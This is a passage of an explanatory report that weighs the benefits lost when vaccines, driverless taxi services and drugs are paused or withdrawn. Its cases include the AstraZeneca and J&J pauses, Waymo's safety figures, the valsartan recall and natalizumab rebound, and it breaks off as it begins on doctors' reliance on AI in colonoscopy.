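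Most of the 127 people saved would be people whom front-line workers would otherwise have infected. The study's charts suggest that a delay gave even a worker in their sixties no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which would mean at most 25 deaths if all 246,700 workers were that old. Pugh and colleagues built their three policies around this conflict between direct and total benefit, and it is why Adibi and colleagues also calculated the risk to each worker.

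For workers aged 30 to 69, the risk of death from waiting was 3.5 to 4.5 times that from taking the AstraZeneca vaccine where transmission was high, and 1.8 to 3.4 times where it was lower. For those under 30, the vaccine was riskier than waiting at both levels of transmission.

Adibi and colleagues thought that suspending the vaccine for younger adults "would have been advisable" on the evidence of late March, when the estimated risk was one case per 100,000 recipients, 40% of cases were fatal and less virus was circulating. They did not conclude that the province had been wrong to pause. Two weeks later the estimated risk had fallen and a new wave of infections had begun, so they recommended the vaccine for everyone over 40, and for those over 30 in high-risk areas. They also said that the province should give front-line workers an mRNA vaccine if it could do so without delay.

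### Why age and infection rates can reverse the answer

The reversal follows from one inequality. Let *v* be the chance that two AstraZeneca doses kill someone, *p* the chance of catching the virus while waiting for the other vaccine, and *f* the chance of dying once infected. If the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths, taking it now is safer than waiting when

0.8 × *p* × *f* > *v*.

In the April reports, *v* is about 2.7 in a million. The death rates below come from the British Columbia study. The two choices are equally risky when the chance of infection is *v* / (0.8 × *f*).

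| Age | Deaths per 1,000 recorded cases | Vaccine now is safer if the chance of infection while waiting exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 0.7 | 1 in 190 |
| 40–49 | 1.3 | 1 in 370 |
| 50–59 | 2.1 | 1 in 610 |
| 60–69 | 9.5 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 70–79 | 38.6 | 1 in 11,300 |

In the table's terms, the European case rates that Pugh and colleagues cite ran from about 1 in 6,700 people to 1 in 66. If those were the chances of infection during the wait, everyone under 70 should wait where the rate was lowest, and nobody over 30 should wait where it was highest. A longer wait raises the chance of infection, *p*, just as a worse outbreak does.

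The table has no row for people in their twenties because the study set their death rate from Covid-19 at zero. With *f* at zero, no outbreak could be bad enough to justify the vaccine, so the finding that the under-30s should wait "regardless of the level of transmission" followed from that input. The finding may still be right, because the study assumed that clots were equally likely at every age, whereas in the Winton group's figures they were more than five times as common in people in their twenties as in people in their sixties. But the study counted only deaths, which leaves out hospital stays and long Covid, both of which favour early vaccination.

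Regulators soon adopted this kind of calculation. EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), published on 23 April, compared benefits and risks at three infection rates, taken from September 2020, January 2021 and March 2021. The Government of Canada's *Recommendations on the use of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), published the same day, used four infection scenarios, the recipient's age and the expected wait for an mRNA dose. Such a calculation leads naturally to an age limit, which forgoes much less benefit than a complete pause because it withdraws the vaccine only from the people who gain least from it.

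### Driverless taxis

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, taking them off the road also causes injuries. The first major case began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country two days later. General Motors turned the pause into a withdrawal in December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business.

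We would need a reliable crash rate for Cruise to estimate what the public lost. A regulator that believes a company misled it has little reason to accept the company's figures, and stopping the service may be the only way to get better ones.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a far longer record. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than with human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to a review of earlier studies in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

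Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of new cars with modern safety aids. The second comparison addresses the objection that the first compares Waymo's new cars with older ones.

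The newest figures are Waymo's own and run to June 2026. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

### A month without Waymo

Suppose Waymo suspended all its driverless service for a month. Its mileage had reached 170.7 million by December 2025. Leaving out Atlanta, which only the later total includes, it drove about 92 million miles in the next six months, or roughly 15 million a month. If human drivers covered the same distance instead, the extra injury crashes would be

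15 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 47,

of which about 3 would involve a serious injury or a death.

But some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and driverless taxis drive some miles empty. If human drivers add *r* miles for each mile Waymo withdraws, the number of extra crashes is 15 × (3.77*r* − 0.67), or about 18 if *r* is one half. The pause would prevent injuries overall only if *r* were below about 0.18.

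The benefit lost by withdrawing a self-driving car service depends on where it operates, just as the benefit lost by withdrawing a vaccine depends on infection rates. Waymo's cars have 6.04 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in San Francisco, and 1.63 fewer in Los Angeles. Replacing Waymo's miles with human driving would therefore add nearly four times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

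The human benchmark is the weakest part of the calculation. Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports, which other researchers can check. But Waymo chose and adjusted the benchmark, and its staff wrote much of the research behind it. The company raises the human rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the month's pause would cause 28 extra injury crashes instead of 47. Waymo concedes that no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison exists. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long objected that Waymo has driven too few miles to show that its cars prevent deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's whole recorded distance.

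Raw accident counts are also a poor measure of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

### Pausing only part of the service

Waymo's actual pauses have been narrower than the one in the example. In May 2026 it stopped freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because its cars had trouble with construction zones. That month it also stopped service in Atlanta after cars drove into floodwater, and Fox 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reported that the company had suspended all service in Texas, on city streets as well as highways. Average crash rates are little help in estimating the benefits lost during the flood pauses, since neither Waymo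 nor a human driver performs as usual on a flooded road.

Waymo resumed freeway trips in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV replied, in effect, that the same thing had happened in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*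 adds that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

Nobody can yet estimate the cost of this ban from Waymo's published comparison, because its human benchmarks exclude freeways. Some passengers will take a slower Waymo ride on city streets, where the company's record is good, and others will take a human-driven car on the freeway. The DMV wants to protect mainly road workers, whose risk has little effect on an average over millions of ordinary miles. The ban leaves the street service running, so most of the measured safety benefit continues while Waymo tries to fix the fault. Vaccine regulators did not have this option with AstraZeneca, because they could change who received the vaccine but could not repair it.

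## Public confidence after a pause

Faranda and colleagues assumed that vaccination would return to its old rate as soon as a pause ended. If a pause frightens people away from vaccines, the losses will continue after it ends. But a pause could instead earn people's trust, which may make them more willing to believe officials who later call a vaccine safe.

### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

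On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine because six women had developed rare blood clots after receiving it. Anthony Fauci, the White House's chief medical adviser on Covid-19, said at the outset that he expected the pause to last "days to weeks, rather than weeks to months" (Advisory Board, 2021). The vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received, so most vaccination continued with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

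A federal advisory committee then put off a recommendation, and some experts who had supported the pause lost patience. Axios' *J&J vaccine pause hurts its reputation* (2021) quotes one of them, the public health professor Leana Wen, warning of "a cost of inaction" that included emboldening anti-vaccine activists. After reviewing the cases, the two agencies lifted the pause on 23 April.

### Trust in the brand

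YouGov was conducting a poll when the agencies announced the pause, so answers given just before and just after the announcement can be compared. The share who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe fell from 52% to 37%, and the share who thought it unsafe rose from 26% to 39%. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not change. In a YouGov poll on 8–11 May, more than two weeks after the pause ended, 45% thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, which reversed about half of the drop.

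Willingness to take the vaccine fell even further. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, based on more than 40,000 responses a week, 47% of unvaccinated adults who wanted a Covid-19 vaccine would have accepted Johnson & Johnson's on 12 April. After the announcement of the pause, 19% would, while demand for the other two brands held steady or rose slightly. The drop was about the same for men and women, although the known cases were in women.

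Some people probably overestimated the danger. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed the CDC's web page about the pause to 557 unvaccinated adults. The page mentioned "a small number of reports" but didn't give the figure, which was six. Among participants who were neutral or negative about Covid-19 vaccines, 69% guessed that there were 100 or more reports, as did 47% of the rest.

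### Willingness to be vaccinated at all

Losing trust in one brand matters much less if people take another instead. The studies of willingness to have any Covid-19 vaccine mostly found little or no change after a pause.

In *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022) used an interrupted time series, which tests whether results after an event depart from the earlier trend. Their data came from a Census Bureau survey run every two weeks from 6 January to 26 April. The trend in the share of adults who were hesitant did not change significantly, but people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness. Because the data end 13 days after the pause began, they cover only about one survey round after it, which is enough to reveal a sudden jump in hesitancy but not a slow rise.

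The COVID States Project, a group of researchers at several American universities, surveyed more than 18,750 people between 1 and 26 April 2021. According to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021), 74% had heard of the pause. The share of people in the two categories most enthusiastic about vaccination was 70% before the pause, 69% during it and 70% afterwards.

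The researchers also re-interviewed 1,143 people who had been unvaccinated when they answered before the pause, which guards against differences between the people surveyed before and after. On average, their attitudes moved slightly towards vaccination. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* attributes this largely to a fair number of hesitant people having since been vaccinated. This is weak evidence that the pause built confidence, because the study had no comparison group of Americans who lived through the same weeks without a pause, and the re-interviews took place on 17–19 April, before the vaccine returned to use.

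A much larger survey did find a small dip in vaccine acceptance. Reinhart (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension*, analysed about 1.5 million responses from American Facebook users. The share who had been vaccinated or would accept a vaccine had been rising steadily. It stopped rising as news of the pause broke, fell by about one percentage point, and returned to its earlier level within days. Reinhart was writing on the day the pause ended and could not tell whether the rise would resume.

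### Why hesitancy seemed to be rising

Several surveys from that spring show hesitancy rising among the unvaccinated, but it could have risen even if the pause frightened nobody, because willing people were leaving that group as they got vaccinated. Suppose 20 adults in every 100 will never accept a vaccine. When 40 of the 100 have been vaccinated, the refusers make up 33% of the remaining 60. When 55 have been vaccinated, they make up 44% of the remaining 45, although nobody has changed their mind.

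This problem also affects the other interrupted time series on the pause, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022). It tracked the daily share of hesitant people among 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. That share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, by 0.4 points a day during it, and not at all afterwards. Over the same three periods, the unvaccinated fell from 68% of all respondents to 64% and then 61%. Multiplying the hesitant share by the unvaccinated share gives the hesitant share of all respondents, which was about 42% before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards. Most of the apparent rise therefore came from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group.

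Reinhart's data fit this explanation. The share of unvaccinated people who gave side effects as a reason for hesitancy rose from 22% to 29%, but the share who said they did not need a Covid-19 vaccine also rose, from 16% to 20%. News of blood clots probably did not cause that second increase.

### People who trusted officials and people who did not

Salmon and colleagues also asked people how information about the pause had affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. Of the respondents, 34% said it increased their trust and 40% said it made no difference. The answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC.

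| Effect on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 47% | 19% |
| Decreased | 13% | 52% |

A pause may therefore earn trust from some people and frighten others. The pause reassured many who already trusted officials, but about half of those who distrusted officials came away trusting the safety system less. This is a problem for a vaccination campaign that has already reached most willing people, because those it still needs to persuade are disproportionately distrustful.

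These answers probably exaggerate how much people's minds changed. In the same survey, 43% of unvaccinated respondents said that the information made them less willing to take a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Mishra and Dexter used counterfactual questions, which ask people what they would have thought if the pause had not happened. In their two groups, about three-quarters reported no change in their intention to get either vaccine. They argue that this method is less likely to overstate a shift, because someone who has always disliked vaccines may use a question about change to express that dislike. But their participants were not a representative sample, so the wording may not explain all of the difference between the two results.

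### An estimate of 11 million lost vaccinations

In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Kohler (2022) reached a far more alarming conclusion from records of doses given. He used the kind of model economists apply to new technologies to estimate how vaccination would have spread without the pause. He estimated that the pause cut first doses by 1.2 million a week, leaving 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. The fall affected all manufacturers' vaccines. It could have led to as many as 47,000 extra cases and 500 extra deaths over nine weeks, far more deaths than the pause was likely to have prevented by avoiding clots.

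Dose records have an advantage over surveys because people do not always do what they say they will. But the estimate depends on how fast vaccination would have slowed without the pause, which came just as the country was running out of people eager to be vaccinated. If the model puts that slowdown a few weeks too late, the estimated effect of the pause will include some of the decline that would have happened anyway.

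Eleven million people is about 4% of American adults. A lasting shift of that size should have appeared in Reinhart's survey, which detected a one-point dip, unless many people stopped seeking a vaccine while still saying they would accept one. A poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, gives Kohler some support. In it, 7% of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any Covid-19 vaccine. A little under half of adults were unvaccinated at the time, so that is about 3% of all adults, or 8 million people. But "less likely" covers people who hesitated for a week as well as people who never got vaccinated, so the true loss was probably well below 11 million.

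### Two studies of AstraZeneca

When some countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021, others kept using it, which allows a comparison that the American pause does not. Two studies compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in countries that did not suspend the vaccine from the change in countries that did.

Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, analysed survey answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries between 12 February and 28 March 2021. They counted people as hesitant if they said they were rather or very unlikely to take "the COVID-19 vaccine". After 17 of the countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, hesitancy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points more there than in the other 11, depending on which personal characteristics the researchers took into account. This is a considerable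 increase, given that 23% of the whole sample was hesitant.

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared vaccinations given up to early May in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not. It excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. The pause was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine and of 1.49 points in the share who had received both doses, but neither result was statistically significant.

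Jain and Lorgelly's result does not rule out a substantial loss. They found a 0.52-point fall with a P-value of 0.86, which implies a 95% confidence interval extending roughly 6 points either side of that estimate. This range includes a loss about as large as the increase in hesitancy that Agosti and colleagues found, and also a gain.

The two studies also measured different things:

- **Brand.** Agosti and colleagues could not separate fear of AstraZeneca's vaccine from fear of vaccines in general. Someone who expected to be offered AstraZeneca's might have answered "unlikely" and later accepted Pfizer's.
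- **Intention.** Telling a survey in March that you will probably refuse a vaccine commits you to nothing when the invitation arrives in May.
- **Timing.** The survey ended less than two weeks after most of the suspensions, when the story was still in the news. The study of uptake continued for several more weeks, after EMA had backed the vaccine and most countries had resumed.

Shortages could also hide refusals. In the spring of 2021 most European countries had more willing people than doses, so if one person refused, another could take the dose and the national total would be the same. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but their study ended before there were doses for everyone, and no adjustment can show how people would behave then.

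The evidence for a rise in hesitancy is also less precise than a sample of 35,390 people would usually provide. Governments decided on the suspensions, so the comparison is between 28 countries, and other events in a few large ones could account for much of the difference. Agosti and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook, and the sample was not representative of the countries' populations. Given both studies, the suspensions most likely made some people more hesitant for a while and reduced vaccination much less, if at all.

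PLOS's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, found little sign that fear had spread to other vaccines in Europe and the United States. It points out that South Africa was in a much worse position, because health workers there were receiving only the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and had no other brand to switch to. When the country followed the American pause, their vaccinations stopped for two weeks, just as a new wave of infections was beginning.

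### Hepatitis B vaccination at birth

In July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service advised delaying the hepatitis B vaccine that babies receive at birth. The vaccine contained thimerosal, a preservative made with mercury. Nobody had shown that it harmed children, but the combined mercury from several vaccines could exceed one federal guideline for exposure. The delay was meant only for babies whose mothers had tested negative for hepatitis B. A version without the preservative was available by September, and the CDC then advised hospitals to resume vaccinating newborns.

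Many hospitals had stopped vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, including some born to infected or untested mothers, and a good number had not resumed routine birth doses a year later. In Michigan, a three-month-old died of hepatitis B after a hospital wrongly recorded the infected mother's test as negative. The hospital had suspended its routine birth dose, which had protected babies from such mistakes.

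Parents' fears were part of the problem, but hospitals had also changed their standing instructions to staff. Each hospital resumed vaccination only when it changed them back, which surveys of public attitudes would not have shown.

### Japan and the HPV vaccine

Japan's experience was far worse. The HPV vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Japan added it to the routine programme for girls in April 2013, but that June, after widely publicised reports of chronic pain and difficulty moving, the health ministry stopped actively recommending it. This was milder than a pause, because girls could still get the vaccine free. But local authorities generally stopped sending families reminders, and coverage fell from about 70% of girls to less than 1%.

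The ministry did not resume its recommendation until April 2022, nearly nine years later. Long before then, a survey of about 30,000 young women in Nagoya had found no link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms.

In a 2020 modelling study in *The Lancet Public Health*, Simms and colleagues projected that the collapse in coverage from 2013 to 2019 would lead to between 5,000 and 5,700 more deaths from cervical cancer among women born from 1994 to 2007 than if coverage had stayed near 70%. Restoring coverage in 2020 and offering the vaccine to those who had missed it could have prevented 3,000 to 3,400 of those deaths. These are lifetime projections, and they depend on how many women take up screening and later vaccination. Even so, most of the harm came from keeping the decision in place after the evidence had improved.

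### What made the damage last

The obvious difference between Japan's decision and the Johnson & Johnson pause is length. Ten days is too short for girls to pass the recommended age for a vaccine or for clinic staff to forget their old routines. A long pause can also look like evidence of danger, since people may reasonably assume that officials would have ended it if the product were safe.

The length of a pause cannot be the whole explanation, because the hepatitis B suspension lasted only about two months. It also had a clear end, the arrival of a vaccine without the preservative, but a stated end helps only if somebody makes sure that vaccination restarts. American vaccination sites could simply start offering the Johnson & Johnson vaccine again, while restarting the hepatitis B birth dose took separate decisions by many hospitals, and Japan's programme needed the ministry and then local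 authorities to act.

How officials explained the return probably mattered too. In April 2021 they described the clotting disorder, acknowledged that it might recur, and explained why the vaccine's benefits outweighed the risk. In 1999, officials called vaccines containing thimerosal safe while asking manufacturers to remove it as soon as possible, which parents could easily hear as a contradiction. Japan's ministry offered no such explanation for years because it had not yet decided to resume. News of a return may also reach slightly fewer people. Morning Consult found that 77% of people had heard about the start of the Johnson & Johnson pause and 72% about its end.

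These three cases cannot show how much each difference mattered. The American pause was shorter than the others, was explained more clearly and affected a vaccine with two good substitutes. It also happened during a pandemic, which gave people an urgent reason to get vaccinated. A ten-day pause of the only vaccine against a disease that few people fear might do more lasting damage.

### If officials had not paused

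The harm a pause does to confidence should be compared with what would have happened without one. If American officials had not paused vaccinations in April 2021, doctors or journalists would probably still have reported the clots. People might then have concluded that the government had known about the danger and kept vaccinating anyway. The PLOS review argues that regulators who are less cautious than the public are a greater long-term threat than regulators who are too cautious.

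No study can directly observe what would have happened to public confidence if the United States had carried on without a pause. Countries that did carry on are imperfect substitutes, since their people also read about the pauses elsewhere. Britain, which kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine, is the nearest example, and Agosti and colleagues report that British polls show no clear effect on hesitancy. But Britain's regulator published reports of suspected side effects throughout, so the British example tells us little about how people react when they discover a danger that officials had not disclosed.

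In November 2017 the manufacturer Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make dengue more severe in people who had never had it. More than 800,000 Filipino children had already received the vaccine. Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. A political scandal and unproven claims about children's deaths followed the announcement, so the vaccine's risk explains only part of the fall. An earlier pause might not have prevented the rest.

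Being open about a danger can reduce vaccination and increase trust at the same time. In a 2021 experiment by Petersen and colleagues, people who read frank information about a Covid-19 vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Surveys taken during a pause can detect the drop in willingness, but the added trust may only help years later, when the same officials recommend another vaccine.

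Suppose a pause would lower the vaccination rate by one percentage point, and continuing until the harm became public would lower it by 20. Considering only public confidence, pausing is better if the chance that the harm is real and will become public is above 1 in 20. The American surveys suggest that one point is a reasonable guess for a short, well-explained pause with substitutes available, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the drop from continuing.

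## People who already rely on the product

People who depend on a daily drug or a piece of software, unlike those who have already been vaccinated, can end up worse off if it is paused or withdrawn than if they had never started using it.

Pausing or withdrawing a product can harm those who rely on it in several ways. When a drug is stopped, an illness may come back more severely than before, which doctors call rebound. A patient may go without treatment between the old drug and the new one. A professional who has let a tool do part of the job may no longer do that part well without it. A company may have built its software and staffing around a product and discarded whatever it used before.

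In the earlier example, a drug raised a patient's health from 50 to 70, and losing it took her down to 45. The 20-point fall back to 50 is forgone benefit, and the other 5 points are transition cost. Stopping carefully can often reduce the transition cost, but that cost is hard to measure. Comparing people who stopped with people who continued gives the full 25 points. To isolate the 5, researchers also need to know how healthy the patient would have been if she had never taken the drug.

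### Contaminated blood-pressure tablets

In July 2018 manufacturers in many countries recalled generic versions of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. Some batches contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. The drug itself was sound and had close substitutes, so it should have been one of the easier products to withdraw.

The pharmacy researcher Cynthia Jackevicius and her colleagues studied 55,461 patients in Ontario who were taking recalled valsartan tablets. All were at least 65, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019). Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019) reports that 84% had filled a prescription for an alternative within a month. But emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11% of patients a month to 0.17%, or about 33 extra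 visits in the first month. The rate fell in later months, and hospital admissions for high blood pressure did not change.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not know why people went. Some may have lost control of their blood pressure, while others may have just needed a new prescription. The second group were inconvenienced and cost the health service money, but their health may have been fine.

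The figures on strokes are more worrying and harder to interpret. Emergency visits and admissions for strokes and mini-strokes did not jump immediately after the recall, but they later rose by 6% and 8% respectively. Untreated high blood pressure could cause a delayed rise like that, but so could ageing, as the patients' average age was 76. According to The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019), the researchers compared patients' records from the 18 months before the recall with those from the 6 months after it. This comparison cannot easily separate the two explanations.

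Three months after the recall, 10.7% of the patients had not filled a prescription for an alternative. Some of them would have stopped treatment or died in that time even without the recall, and others may have taken more of another blood-pressure drug they already had.

A much larger American study found almost no interruption in treatment. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared 13.8 million users of valsartan and two related drugs, which manufacturers partly recalled later in the same year as valsartan, with 23.4 million users of similar drugs that stayed on sale. In the quarter after the valsartan recall, the share of patients switching drugs rose by 8.5 percentage points more among users of the recalled drugs than in the comparison group. The share of days for which patients had tablets,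 about 86% before the recall, rose by half a percentage point relative to the comparison group.

That reassuring result comes from pharmacy records without insurance enrolment dates, so the researchers stopped counting each patient on the last day covered by a prescription. Anyone who gave up treatment for good therefore left the data instead of counting as untreated. The records also contained no diagnoses or blood-pressure readings. The study is good evidence that most people switched without a long interruption, but weak evidence about the minority who may have stopped altogether, the group that worried the Ontario researchers.

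The cancer risk was small enough for patients to replace their tablets in an orderly way. *Hypertension trials update* reports that EMA estimated 22 extra cancers over the lifetimes of 100,000 people if they all took the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years. If the risk builds up evenly, one more month of tablets for all 55,461 Ontario patients would cause at most 0.17 cancers. The first month of the recall led to about 200 emergency visits for each cancer that a month's delay would have caused. A liver cancer is far worse than an emergency visit, but a month's delay would still have done little harm if patients had used it to arrange a replacement. The FDA in effect allowed such a delay by advising patients to keep taking their tablets until they had an alternative.

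### Voxelotor

Pfizer's withdrawal of voxelotor in September 2024 was more abrupt. Voxelotor treats sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. When the faulty haemoglobin releases oxygen, it clumps together and bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. These cells break down early, which causes anaemia, and block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain known as crises. Voxelotor binds to haemoglobin and helps it hold on to oxygen, so fewer cells sickle.

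Patients taking voxelotor had lost a drug that clearly raised haemoglobin but may not have reduced their pain crises. In the main trial, 274 people aged 12 to 65 took a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. After 24 weeks, haemoglobin had risen enough to count as a response in 51% of the high-dose group and 7% of the placebo group, according to *Development of curative therapies for sickle cell disease*. Patients had an average of 2.77 crises a year on the high dose and 3.19 on the placebo. If that difference was real, an average patient would have one extra crisis every two to three years without the drug. But the review *Rethinking Sickle Cell Disease as a Systemic Vasculopathy* concludes that nobody had shown conclusively that voxelotor reduced pain crises or organ damage.

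In a trial of patients with leg ulcers, 8 of the 88 people taking the sickle cell drug voxelotor died, according to *Drug development for sickle cell disease*. Pfizer stopped distributing the drug, recalled existing stock and ended every trial of it. *Anemia in a Cohort of Greek Patients with Sickle Cell Disease* links the withdrawal to a high number of deaths at sites where malaria is common. If malaria contributed to those deaths, patients in Europe and North America may have faced much less danger, and restricting the drug might have protected those at risk while others kept taking it. But if Pfizer could not explain the deaths, it had little basis for deciding which patients could take the drug safely.

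The main trial compared people taking voxelotor with people who were not, so it shows roughly what users lose by going back to their earlier condition. It cannot show whether stopping suddenly leaves them worse off than before they took it, which is plausible because the red cells the drug had protected would all become vulnerable within a short time. Only a follow-up of people who stopped could measure this effect, and the easiest way to do one was through the trials that Pfizer ended. The Greek paper reports anxiety, frustration and disappointment among patients and their doctors after the withdrawal of sickle cell drugs, but gives no rate of medical harm from stopping.

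The withdrawal of crizanlizumab, another sickle cell drug, was gentler on patients. European regulators took it off the market in 2023 because a large trial found no significant reduction in crises compared with placebo. The trial raised no new safety concerns, and patients in several regions could still get the drug through compassionate use, which supplies a medicine outside the normal market to people who need it. For patients who believed the drug was helping them, staying on it posed little known danger, though it may also have had little benefit.

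### Natalizumab and the return of multiple sclerosis

Researchers know much more about stopping natalizumab, partly because all patients once lost access to it at the same time during a safety scare. Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells damage the brain and spinal cord, by keeping those cells out of the brain. This also weakens the brain's defences against a common virus, which can then cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or disables.

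In February 2005, three months after the FDA approved natalizumab, its makers Biogen and Elan suspended it because trial patients had developed PML, a brain infection. In 2006, after re-examining more than 3,000 trial patients, Yousry and colleagues estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. The FDA allowed the drug back that June, but only for people who joined a registry and had regular checks for signs of PML. These patients could then weigh a known risk against their illness.

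The pause also served as an unplanned experiment. O'Connor and colleagues examined eight months of records from 1,866 patients in three trials that the suspension had interrupted. The review *Natalizumab in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that among the 544 who took no other drug, disease activity returned and peaked four to seven months after they stopped natalizumab. These patients had not stopped because they were getting worse, which removes a common source of bias. But because everyone stopped, there was no comparison group still taking the drug.

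Later randomised trials compared patients who stopped taking natalizumab with patients who stayed on it. In RESTORE, researchers interrupted treatment for 24 weeks, and 7 of the 41 patients who took no replacement drug showed disease activity. According to *Clinical and radiologic rebound after discontinuation of natalizumab therapy*, activity began 12 weeks after stopping, whether patients switched to an older drug or took nothing, while brain scans of those who continued natalizumab showed no new activity. In a pilot trial, *Interferon beta 1b following natalizumab discontinuation*, all 10 patients who stayed on natalizumab avoided a relapse for a year, compared with 7 of the 9 who switched to interferon. A trial of 19 people is far too small to be conclusive by itself.

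Patients with multiple sclerosis who stop taking natalizumab lose its benefit, but it is disputed whether they end up worse off than if they had never taken it. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* describes small studies in which 10–40% of patients had a rebound beyond their previous level of illness, but notes that in data from the large trials the disease returned only to the level expected before treatment. Both findings could be right, because a severe rebound in a minority may barely change an average over hundreds of patients, especially if others do better than expected. The rebound rate in the small studies may also be too high, because doctors are more likely to report an alarming relapse than an ordinary one.

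But even an ordinary relapse can do permanent damage. *Multiple Sclerosis Disease Activity and Disability Following Discontinuation of Natalizumab for Pregnancy* (Hellwig, Tokic and colleagues, 2022) reports on 274 pregnancies in women who stopped the drug shortly before or early in pregnancy. A year after giving birth, more than 10% of the women still had significant disability from relapses that followed the stop. Restarting natalizumab soon after delivery was not associated with fewer of these relapses. Pregnancy and childbirth themselves affect multiple sclerosis, so the 10% figure should not be applied to everyone whose treatment stops. But the study does show that a regulator cannot always undo the harm of a pause by ending it.

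### Doctors who have got used to AI

People can also come to depend on a tool because they practise less without it. In colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using one.

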